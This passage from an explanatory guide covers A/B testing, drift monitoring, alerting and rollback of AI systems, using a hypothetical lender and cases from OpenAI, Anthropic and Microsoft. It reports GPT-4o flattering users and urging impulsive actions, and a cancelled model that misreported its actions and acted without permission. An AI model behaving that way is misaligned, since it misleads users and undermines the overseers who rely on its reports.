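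The guardrail on complaints should determine the length of this experiment. The main measure needs only about 8,100 conversations in each arm, so a team that planned for that measure alone could stop after three and a half weeks, but it would have only a 57% chance of detecting the rise in complaints.

Repeat customers raise the number of conversations needed, as related questions did in the test set. If each customer has two conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the lender needs 30% more conversations, or nearly eight weeks of traffic.

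Small experiments can also show large improvements that larger experiments don't reproduce. Kohavi and his co-authors re-examined a published finding that rounded buttons raised click-through rates by 55%. That study had 919 visits, but detecting a 2% relative improvement would have taken about 516,000 users in each arm. In three new experiments with roughly two to three million users each, the estimated improvements were between 0.16% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

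### Looking at the results early

A team that sees new results on a dashboard every morning may be tempted to stop a six-week experiment early. If the two versions are equally good and the team stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 15% with weekly checks and about 30% with daily checks. The measured difference fluctuates around zero as data arrive, so each check is another chance to find it far enough from zero to count as significant.

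*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports on a simulated survey in which nothing had any effect. When run after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while tests designed for continuous monitoring kept the rate below 5%.

The lender can use a **fixed end**, testing for a difference once, after six weeks. Or it can use a **group sequential design**, planning a limited number of looks and requiring stronger evidence at each. In a classic version by the statistician Stuart Pocock, the lender could look six times but would require a p-value below about 0.014 each time instead of 0.05. An experiment that never stopped early would need about 25% more conversations than a fixed-end test to have the same power.

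The third method is **always-valid inference**. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values that remain valid whenever the user decides to stop the experiment. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes a related method that Adobe has since built into its commercial testing software. Always-valid inference is less sensitive because it also limits false alarms at later looks, which will never happen if the experiment has a deadline.

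*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) makes that criticism and proposes a group sequential design for Meta. From the fifth day, software estimates the probability that the final result will pass the usual test. It recommends launching the change if the probability is high and abandoning it if the probability is low. When applied to about 2,000 online experiments, the design took 8 days on average instead of 14. It allowed a false positive rate of 10%. The paper leaves an experimental comparison with always-valid methods for later.

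Perini and colleagues also found that staff often delay acting on a recommendation while they wait for guardrail metrics to settle. Continuing a test after a signal to abandon it gives a poor version more chances to pass by luck, so the researchers want an automated agent to enforce the decision. The lender should be careful about automating launch decisions this way, because a convincing early gain on the main measure is little evidence about complaints, which take the full six weeks to measure. A better rule for the assistant would allow the test to stop early for harm or lack of benefit, but not allow a launch until the guardrail metric has its full sample.

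Stopping an experiment early also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because experiments are more likely to stop when random variation makes the new version look better. This bias is called the winner's curse, and Perini and colleagues recommend adjusting the estimate downward before using it.

### Sample ratio mismatch

Before comparing complaints, the team should count the customers in each arm. Suppose it planned an even split but has 10,000 customers on the new version and 10,600 on the old one. Chance typically moves the difference by about 144, the square root of the 20,600 total. The gap of 600 is more than four times that, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. The likely explanation for this imbalance, known as a sample ratio mismatch, is a fault. The team needs the counts as well as the percentages, because a split of 1,000 and 1,060 has the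 same ratio but would occur by chance about one time in five.

Missing data on a small share of customers can reverse an experiment's result. Suppose 10,600 people used each version once, and 265 (2.5%) complained about the new version and 212 (2%) about the old. The new version crashed for 600 customers before the system logged their conversations, and 90 of them complained. The log then shows 175 complaints among 10,000 customers for the new version, or 1.75%, against 2% for the old. The new version looks better only because the log leaves out the customers who had a crash, 15% of whom complained.

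Something similar happened at the news site MSN, according to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, published in September 2020. A team increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, expecting more engagement, but measured a decrease. Some people had used the longer carousel so much that software wrongly classified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team fixed the problem, it measured a significant increase.

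In research published in 2019, Microsoft found mismatches in about 6% of its experiments. In 2018, LinkedIn reported a rate of about 10% among experiments that counted only users who met some condition, such as visiting a certain page. Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions* found no other companies with published figures, so nobody knows how common the fault is at smaller firms.

Microsoft hides an experiment's results until the experiment passes this check, using a strict threshold of p < 0.0005 to limit false alarms. If an experiment fails the check, analysts look for the cause by browser, device or other segment. LinkedIn's automatic checks, described in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), also count new and returning users separately. The lender shouldn't delete 600 customers from the larger arm, because that would even up the numbers without bringing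 back the missing customers.

### Subgroups and surprising wins

The new assistant may do worse with customers who write in a second language. If they make up 10% of customers, the experiment will have about 1,380 of their conversations in each arm. That is enough to detect a rise in their complaint rate with 80% power only if the rate nearly doubles, from 2% to 3.8%. The lender could run the experiment longer for this group or have supervisors read more of the group's conversations.

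Checking many groups can instead produce false alarms. Even if the versions are equally good, ten independent subgroup tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. The team should name the few groups it is most concerned about in advance, and test any other surprising difference in a new experiment.

A significant overall gain can be false too, especially if most ideas fail. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, point out that a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the gain is false. With 80% power, the chance is

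0.025 × share that fail / (0.025 × share that fail + 0.8 × share that succeed)

The formula uses 0.025 because only half of the false alarms look like improvements. The table applies the formula to success rates collected in Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) and by the software company GrowthBook.

| Company | Share of ideas that helped | Date of source | Chance that a significant gain is false |
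|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 10% | 2007 | 22% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 2009, 2017 | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 2014 | 15% |
| Booking.com | 10% | 2020 | 22% |
| Google | As low as 4% | 2020 | 44% |

Companies count success differently, and these figures cover product ideas in general, not new versions of AI models. A model that has passed careful tests may be more likely to succeed. Still, the lender can easily check a surprising gain by running a new experiment. If one idea in ten succeeds, a second significant gain would cut the risk of a false positive from 22% to under 1%.

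### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed offline tests and done well with users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model was sycophantic (it flattered people and agreed with them too readily). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision.

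The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, safety tests and an experiment with a small number of users, and had experts try the model. The offline tests looked good, and the users in the experiment seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it.

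OpenAI then chose to launch on the strength of favorable numbers, despite a few testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, late that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

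Fortune (2025) reports that a user known as Pliny compared the system prompts. The earlier one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the revised one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the cause went beyond the prompt's wording and saw sycophancy as a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful. OpenAI's account of the reward signals supports that view.

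OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The experiment had the same weakness, because it measured ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use, all of which could improve when a model tells people what they want to hear. It didn't measure whether the advice was sound, or what happened to people who followed it. Ratings were also used in training, so the experiment partly tested whether the model had learned to please users. A larger sample would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

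The lender could make the same mistake. An assistant that tells customers they are right to skip a payment may get better ratings and fewer complaints, at least until those customers are charged late fees. Missed payments are a useful guardrail metric because they don't depend on how customers felt about the conversation.

OpenAI had a case for launching, because a company that let any tester's vague discomfort block a release would release very little, and experts can dislike changes that help users. But it could have postponed the launch and tested whether the unease was justified. At the lender, supervisors who find a new version "too nice" could read 200 replies from each version to customers who are mistaken about a fee, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes a reply. If the old version agrees with the customer's mistake in 10 replies and the new one does so in 30, the supervisors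 have found a real problem.

A slower release would also have affected fewer of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI might have taken longer to recognize the problem, because it relied on feedback from the full release to do so.

OpenAI changed its release rules in response. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the user experiments look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its experiments, explain even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

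### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic had a comparable problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
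- On April 16, it told the model to keep its replies short, after weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The changes affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish users' reports from normal variation in feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* had described the same difficulty with faults in August and September 2025. Keeping a random group of users on the old settings would have made a decline easier to see, provided Anthropic measured the quality of the work and not just speed. For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, the company has promised broader tests, gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change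 runs for a while before more users receive it.

In the summer of 2026, other companies also withdrew AI features within days of launching them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), it did so because the model had become worse in two areas: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI had written in its account of the GPT-4o case that it used tests of deception more to track progress than to block launches. The 2026 decision suggests that such results now have more influence on launch decisions.

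In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the halt but argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying behavior, so OpenAI would need to show that any improvement also holds in situations those tests don't cover.

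## Monitoring a system in use

After a full release, the team no longer has a comparison group on the old version, so it has to recognize a decline by comparing the system with its own past. True outcomes are the best evidence, but they arrive last. Until then, the team relies on quicker signals, which are weaker evidence of whether the system's decisions are right.

### Signals from fastest to slowest

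| Signal | What the lender measures | When a problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| Service health | Failed requests, response times | Within minutes |
| Data quality | Gaps, wrong units, late files | With each batch |
| Input drift | The mix of incomes, jobs and channels among applicants | Days to weeks |
| Output drift | Scores and approval rates | Days to weeks |
| Overrides and complaints | How often officers reject the model's proposals, and what customers report | Weeks |
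| True outcomes | Missed first payments, then defaults | Weeks for first payments, twelve months for defaults |

Service faults are easy to detect because a failed request leaves an error in the log. On June 16, 2026, requests to several of Anthropic's models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the error rate reached about 10%. Anthropic posted its first public notice at 17:29, according to its incident report, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). A reply that arrives on time but gives worse advice leaves no error in the log, and Anthropic has twice taken weeks to find faults of that kind.

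*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic papers and 36 publications by practitioners, such as blog posts and white papers. It found that tools built for machine learning often leave out service health, so teams use separate software for it. At the lender, a data engineer might see slow responses from the credit bureau on one dashboard while a data scientist tries to explain missing credit histories on another. A shared timeline that also records every release and settings change would help them connect the two.

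The 136 publications most often reported monitoring model performance, data drift and anomalies. Only one reported monitoring business value or user engagement. The researchers suggest this may be because people think these are simple to measure. Even if the lender's losses are simple to measure, they belong on the dashboard, because a model can look stable while the lender loses money.

Overrides need more interpretation. Suppose officers normally overturn 200 of the model's 4,000 proposed refusals a month. A rise to 300 is far more than chance would produce, and if most of the extra cases came by phone, the team can start by investigating phone cases. A fall to 50 could mean that the model has improved or that officers have stopped reading the files. The time officers spend on each file would help show which.

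Complaints are also an unrepresentative sample. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), includes a workshop participant's warning that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Customers who don't know how to complain, or don't realize the assistant misled them, won't be counted.

### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

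The data that a model meets in use can change in two ways. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome, their joint distribution is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Input drift, also called data drift, is a change in P(x), the mix of cases. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome for a given kind of case. A lender's advertising campaign that brings in more young applicants changes the mix, but the model may still score each of them correctly. If rents rise sharply, people with the same income, job and credit history as last year's borrowers may default more often. The model gives them the same scores as before, so the change shows up only in their repayments.

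A team can therefore detect input drift and output drift without ground truth, but it needs outcomes to confirm concept drift. Naveed and colleagues note that methods that use only inputs may detect shifts that don't affect performance.

Terminology can hide this distinction. Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" in one place for a shift in the model's predictions and in another for a shift in the true outcomes. The lender can measure a shift in predictions the same day but has to wait a year to measure a shift in outcomes. A dashboard that shows "no label drift" should specify which shift the term refers to.

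Missed first payments show the lender some outcomes early, but they leave out borrowers who pay on time at first and default later, for example after losing a job in the eighth month.

### Measuring drift

The most widely used measure of change in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts applicants into groups, such as score bands, and compares each group's old share p with its new share q:

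PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Σ means adding up the results for all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose last year's applicants divided evenly into four bands, from lowest to highest risk, and this month's shares are 15%, 25%, 25% and 35%. The middle bands add nothing. The lowest band adds −0.10 × ln(0.15 / 0.25), or 0.051, and the highest adds 0.10 × ln(0.35 / 0.25), or 0.034, so the index is about 0.085.

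By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. This month's index would be below 0.1, although a tenth of applicants have changed band. If the lender approves everyone in the lowest band and refuses everyone in the highest, its approval rate has fallen from 60% to 50%. That exceeds the lender's own limit of four percentage points on changes in approval rates, so the lender would still detect the shift.

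The customary levels are also the same regardless of the number of applicants and bands. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites earlier work showing that the index value that counts as unusual falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of bands. For a lender with 10,000 applicants a month, four bands and a much larger reference sample, the index would exceed 0.0008 by chance only about one month in 20. At a branch with 100 applicants a month and ten bands, it would exceed 0.1 by chance about one month in three. An alarm level of 0.1 could therefore miss real changes across the lender as a whole and would often raise false alarms at the branch.

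Two-sample tests take the sample size into account. They give the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. For a numerical column such as income, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of applicants with an income of x or less, and D is the largest gap in F(x) between two samples. At the 5% level, D is significant if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. When the lender compares one day's 330 applications with 10,000 earlier ones, the gap must be at least 7.6 percentage points to be significant. When it compares two months of 10,000 applications each, 1.9 points is enough. If the share of applicants earning less than 2,800 rose from 50% to 52%, the monthly test would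 detect drift, even if the rise changed hardly any decisions.

Testing one column at a time can miss new combinations. Suppose fraudsters start to pair high incomes with newly opened bank accounts. Neither high incomes nor new accounts become noticeably more common, but the combination does. To find such changes, the team can train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones:

1. Mix equal numbers of old and new applications, and label each one "old" or "new".
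2. Train the classifier on half of them.
3. Test it on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means it can't tell them apart.
4. If it can, find out which columns it used.

With 2,000 test cases, chance moves the classifier's accuracy about one percentage point either side of 50%, so 55% is strong evidence of a change. The team must first remove columns such as the application date, which would let the classifier separate the two periods perfectly without revealing anything useful. Like the other tests, this one can detect a real change that has no effect on lending.

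### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

The same classifier can help estimate how well the model is doing on new cases. Suppose phone applications made up 20% of the loans in the test set, and the model was wrong on 15% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 11%. Phone applications now make up 40% of loans. The team gives each phone loan in the test set a weight of 2 and every other loan a weight of 0.75, so that the old data match the new mix. The estimated error rate rises to 12%.

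With many columns, the team can't work out the weights by hand, so it uses a classifier to estimate the probability c that a case is new. The weight is then c / (1 − c). For a phone applicant, c is two-thirds, so the weight is 2.

This method assumes that P(y | x) has not changed, so that today's phone applicants repay at the same rate as earlier ones with the same details. It also assumes that the old data include enough people like the new ones. If a campaign attracts students and the test set contained none, no weighting can show how the model performs on students.

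A second method uses the model's own scores. If the model is calibrated, the expected number of defaults is the sum of all borrowers' scores, and the expected precision is the average score of the people it flags. The lender's 6,000 loans a month have an average score of 5%, so it expects 300 defaults. If riskier people apply and the average rises to 6%, the estimate rises to 360.

If the applicants stay the same but higher rents raise their true average risk to 8%, the scores will still add up to 300 expected defaults, while 480 borrowers will default. Each extra default turns a gain of 250 into a loss of 4,000, so the 180 extra defaults cost 765,000 a month. If the lender waits until the first month's loans are twelve months old, it will have made about a year's worth of such loans, at a cost of more than nine million.

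Some teams run a second model alongside the first and watch how often the two disagree, which can expose a fault in one of them. But two models trained on the same set of old loans will probably both underestimate the effect of higher rents.

These estimates are more useful as a reason to investigate than as reassurance. When one gets worse, the lender can check outcomes that arrive sooner, such as credit bureau records or payments missed in the first three months. For the assistant, the team can get labels within days by having supervisors grade a random sample of conversations.

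### False alarms and alert fatigue

Suppose a larger lender tests 200 features every day at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it can expect ten false alarms a day (200 × 0.05), or about 300 a month. If one real fault a month sets off one alert, about one alert in 300 is real. At 15 minutes each, the false alarms take two and a half hours a day, and the staff soon learn to close alerts without reading them. This alert fatigue makes them likely to miss the real one.

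The ten alarms will arrive unevenly because income, savings and loan size tend to move together. A quiet week may precede a day with forty alarms, which a new analyst could easily mistake for an emergency.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and test each feature at the 0.025% level. The lender would then have a false alarm on at most about one day in 20. But the income gap needed to trigger an alert on a day with 330 applications rises from 7.6 to about 12 percentage points, so the team will find smaller faults later. Testing fewer features loses less sensitivity. The team can leave out features that barely affect the score and, as Meta did, group those that move together.

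Monitoring software can also measure the effect of a shift in a feature's distribution before alerting anyone. It reweights the month's applications to restore the old distribution and calculates how much the approval rate changes. If the rate changes by less than 0.1 percentage points, the shift can wait for the weekly review. Alerts that need action the same day should name the person responsible and the first thing to check. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to do once a system had detected an anomaly.

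Repeated testing of a single measure also causes false alarms. A monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. The lender's stopping rule avoids this by requiring missed first payments to be at least a quarter above forecast for two months in a row. With a forecast of 120 a month, the limit is 150, and two such months in a row would almost never occur by chance. But if the true rate rises by exactly a quarter, each month has only about an even chance of reaching the limit, and the rule takes six months on average to trigger.

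A sequential test combines the evidence from many small excesses. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), one of the techniques listed by Naveed and colleagues, works well here. The forecast is 28 missed payments a week, and a rise of a quarter would make it 35. The team sets a reference value halfway between the two, at 31.5, and each week updates a running total S with the new count x:

S = max(0, previous S + x − 31.5)

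The total stays near zero while payments are normal, because most weekly counts are below 31.5 and the total can't become negative. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds 20. Suppose the counts over six weeks are 33, 36, 38, 30, 37 and 36. No single week is unusual, since chance often moves the count by five and sometimes by ten. But the total goes from 1.5 to 6, 12.5, 11, 16.5 and then 21, which triggers the alarm.

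With these settings, the method detects a 25% rise in six or seven weeks on average and gives a false alarm roughly once in ten years. The two-month rule gives fewer false alarms, so the lender could use the running total to start an investigation and keep the two-month rule for stopping the model. The always-valid tests used in experiments limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm. Because monitoring has no end date, it is usually more practical to limit how often false alarms occur.

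### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

Outcomes can mislead a team when people act on the model's predictions. Suppose a hospital model monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without early treatment. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations. If the 20 patients it missed get no early treatment, 40 patients deteriorate, only 20 of whom were flagged, so the model's recall appears to be 50% and its precision 10%.

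| | Without early treatment | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |

The model appears to have become much worse, although doctors used its warnings to prevent 60 people from deteriorating. If doctors had prevented all 80 cases, its recorded precision would be zero. A hospital that switches off any model whose precision falls below 20% would switch off this one.

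Retraining on these records can do more harm. The flagged patients had a 40% risk of deteriorating without early treatment, but they were treated, and only 10% deteriorated. Unless the new model takes the treatment into account, it estimates a risk of about 10% for patients with the same symptoms. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the new model raises no alert for these patients, and more of them deteriorate. The next round of retraining could restore the alerts and start the cycle again.

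The hospital could retrain only on patients from before the alerts began, but those records become outdated. It could instead record each treatment and estimate what would have happened without it. That works only if some similar patients went untreated for reasons recorded in the data. Randomly withholding alerts would give the clearest answer, where that is ethical.

The lender has more freedom to experiment. Suppose a model selects 500 borrowers a month for an early phone call offering a payment plan, and the lender leaves a random 50 of them uncalled. If about 30% of the uncalled borrowers miss a payment, the lender can estimate that rate to within about four percentage points after a year. It can use this group to test and retrain the model, and can end the experiment if it finds that calls prevent many missed payments.

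Feedback can also make a poor model look accurate, as when charging risky applicants higher rates causes some of the predicted defaults. Rao and colleagues note a shortage of research on feedback between people and AI systems. One of their participants wanted to know how drift monitoring should change when it quickly leads to interventions. In the hospital example, the doctors' response causes the fall in precision, though it looks like concept drift.

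### Three faults at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. Users had begun reporting worse replies in early August, and the company began investigating late that month.

| Fault | Effect | Share of traffic | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 5, some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released from September 4 |
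| From August 25, some servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | No figure published | Rolled back on September 2 |
| From late August, new code triggered a hidden compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the options | No figure published | Rolled back on September 4 and 12, depending on the model |

The first fault became much worse on August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of requests misrouted because each user sends many requests. Someone who sends 50 requests, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice,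 follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor replies while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

In December 2024, engineers worked around an error that occasionally dropped the most probable word. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the error's cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper compiler bug. That bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

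Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these measures failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the tests missed the decline that users described. The tests were also noisy, and the company admits relying on them too heavily. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

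Averages can hide such a fault. Suppose Claude normally fails 10% of a set of test questions, but fails 50% of them on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of questions go there, the overall failure rate rises to 10.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, Anthropic would need about 140,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. If it tested the affected servers separately, about 20 answers from each kind of server would be enough. Logs should therefore record which server, version and settings produced each answer, so that a team can compare them.

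Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and build tools to investigate users' reports without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Continuous tests on live systems would probably help most, because a test on a correctly configured server can't find a fault in how requests reach it.

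### Later complaints about Claude Code and Codex

The new measures did not stop changes to the product from making Claude Code worse in spring 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints in Fortune on April 14, nine days before Anthropic explained the decline. At first, the company's tests and its employees' use of the product had again failed to reproduce the problems.

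One reason was that employees did not use quite the same product as customers. An internal experiment and a separate display change both made it harder to reproduce the bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

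The bug may have shown up earlier in the amount of computing used per session. Each deletion prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A sudden rise in computing doesn't prove that answers have become worse, but it would have given engineers a date and a group of sessions to examine.

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. The company's main measures and its employees' experience showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults rather than a single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a separate bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages in the middle of a reply.

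The team found the hardware problem partly by training models to relate Codex's hourly user retention rate to the server, software version, time of day and other details. It also linked user feedback to the exact hardware behind each conversation, moved all employees to the customers' setup and removed more than 60 optional settings that made faults harder to isolate.

The complaints arose partly because people were using the product differently. In a growing share of sessions, Codex summarized the conversation to free up space and continued from the summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Customers were also connecting more outside tools. These changes are input drift, and a test set of short, simple tasks would have shown no decline. Tibo acknowledges that the investigation found no single cause for all the complaints, so some of them remain unexplained.

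### NIST's map of monitoring

NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, and focuses mainly on generative AI. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the lender.

| Category | What the lender could monitor | Difficulties in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Defaults, calibration and drift | Missing ground truth; no established baselines or alarm levels |
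| Operations | Failed requests, response times and costs | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Overrides, and how customers use the assistant's advice | Little research on feedback effects or what users intend |
| Security | Attempts to obtain another customer's details | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the systems follow the law and the lender's policies | Complex, changing rules; little tracking of misuse |
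| Large-scale impacts | Whether some communities lose access to credit | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs can miss harm spread over many people |

Other problems affect every category. Organizations lack trusted standards for monitoring methods, share little information about incidents, and struggle to pay for monitoring and find qualified staff. Monitoring can also invade users' privacy, a conflict Anthropic's engineers faced. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the report suggests researchers may be neglecting them.

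The report catalogs difficulties but doesn't provide instructions. It draws on published papers and notes on what invited experts said, so it can't show how common each problem is. It also leaves open how often to monitor. For the lender, a reasonable frequency depends on how quickly harm builds up and evidence arrives. The lender can check service health every minute, data with each batch, drift every week, and calibration when each monthly group of loans reaches twelve months.

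### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. Under *Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a provider must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The monitoring system must actively and systematically collect and analyze performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, so that the provider can check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

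The analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. At the lender, the assistant might start advising customers to include bonuses when they state their income in a loan application. The loan model would then receive higher income figures even though nobody earned more. A team that monitored each system separately could mistake this for a change in the customers.

The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. According to the law firm Steptoe, the July 2026 amendment kept the duty to have a plan but replaced the binding template with guidance that includes a template. Article 72 does not specify any metric, alarm level or frequency. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance may build the required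 elements into monitoring systems they already have under those rules, if doing so gives equivalent protection.

The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish the guidance. Under the AI Act Service Desk's timeline, providers could have the template for only three months before the rules start to apply to uses such as credit scoring. To have twelve months of outcomes by then, the lender needs complete records of the loans it makes in December 2026.

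## Stopping, rolling back and repairing a system

When monitoring shows a possible fault, the team has to decide whether to leave the system running while it investigates. Several measures are milder than a shutdown, but each works only if the team has prepared it in advance.

### Six ways to intervene

The table runs from the mildest measure to the strongest.

| Measure | At the lender | What must be ready |
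|---|---|---|
| Tighten a threshold | Lower the cut-off for approval from a 5.9% risk of default to 4% | A setting that staff can change without new code, and figures showing what each cut-off does to approvals |
| Send cases to people | Officers decide phone applications without seeing the score | Enough trained officers, and guidance on deciding without a score |
| Disable one feature | The assistant answers questions but can't move payment dates | A separate switch for each tool, and a message telling customers what to do instead |
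| Roll back | The previous version of the loan model returns | A stored copy with its pipeline code and settings, and a recent rehearsal |
| Switch to a fallback | The ten-factor scorecard replaces the model | A fallback that has passed its own tests and doesn't depend on the suspect part |
| Shut down | The lender stops making loan decisions | A stop control, a notice to applicants and a plan for cases in progress |

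A milder measure may not address the fault. If the model has stopped receiving data on missed payments, lowering the cut-off means refusing more applicants who are reliable while still accepting some whose missed payments are absent from the model's data. Sending cases to people requires more staff. If an officer needs an extra half hour per file without the score, the 2,000 phone applications a month require about six more officers, and all 10,000 applications require about 31.

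A shutdown can also do damage. If someone stops the assistant halfway through rescheduling a payment, it may have canceled the old date without setting a new one. The stop control should either let such a transaction finish or undo it.

### Why a rollback can fail

Rolling back to a version that worked before can still cause a fault, because that version worked with the data and software of its time. Suppose the data engineer has since switched the pipeline from monthly to annual incomes and the team has retrained the model to match. If the lender restores only the old model, that model will treat an income of 24,000 a year as 24,000 a month, which is the same fault that the supplier's unit change caused.

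Cut-offs can also cause trouble. The scorecard gives points rather than probabilities, so if the decision rule still refuses everyone with a result above 0.059, it will refuse every applicant.

Other systems may also have adapted to the new version. If the new assistant saved its notes on customers in a new format, the old one may not be able to read them, so a customer who was promised a waived fee would have to explain the case again. The supplier may have withdrawn the older language model. A rollback also removes any security fixes made since the old version.

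The lender can avoid most of this by storing the model, pipeline code, cut-off and settings as one release and restoring them together. It should keep old columns alongside new ones as long as any version it might restore needs them. It can also run the previous version on a sample of each day's applications, with the scores hidden. If that version crashes or its approval rate jumps, the team learns that the rollback is broken before having to use it. Even a working rollback can be slow. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, so a team may need a quicker measure in the meantime.

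### A rule for stopping under uncertainty

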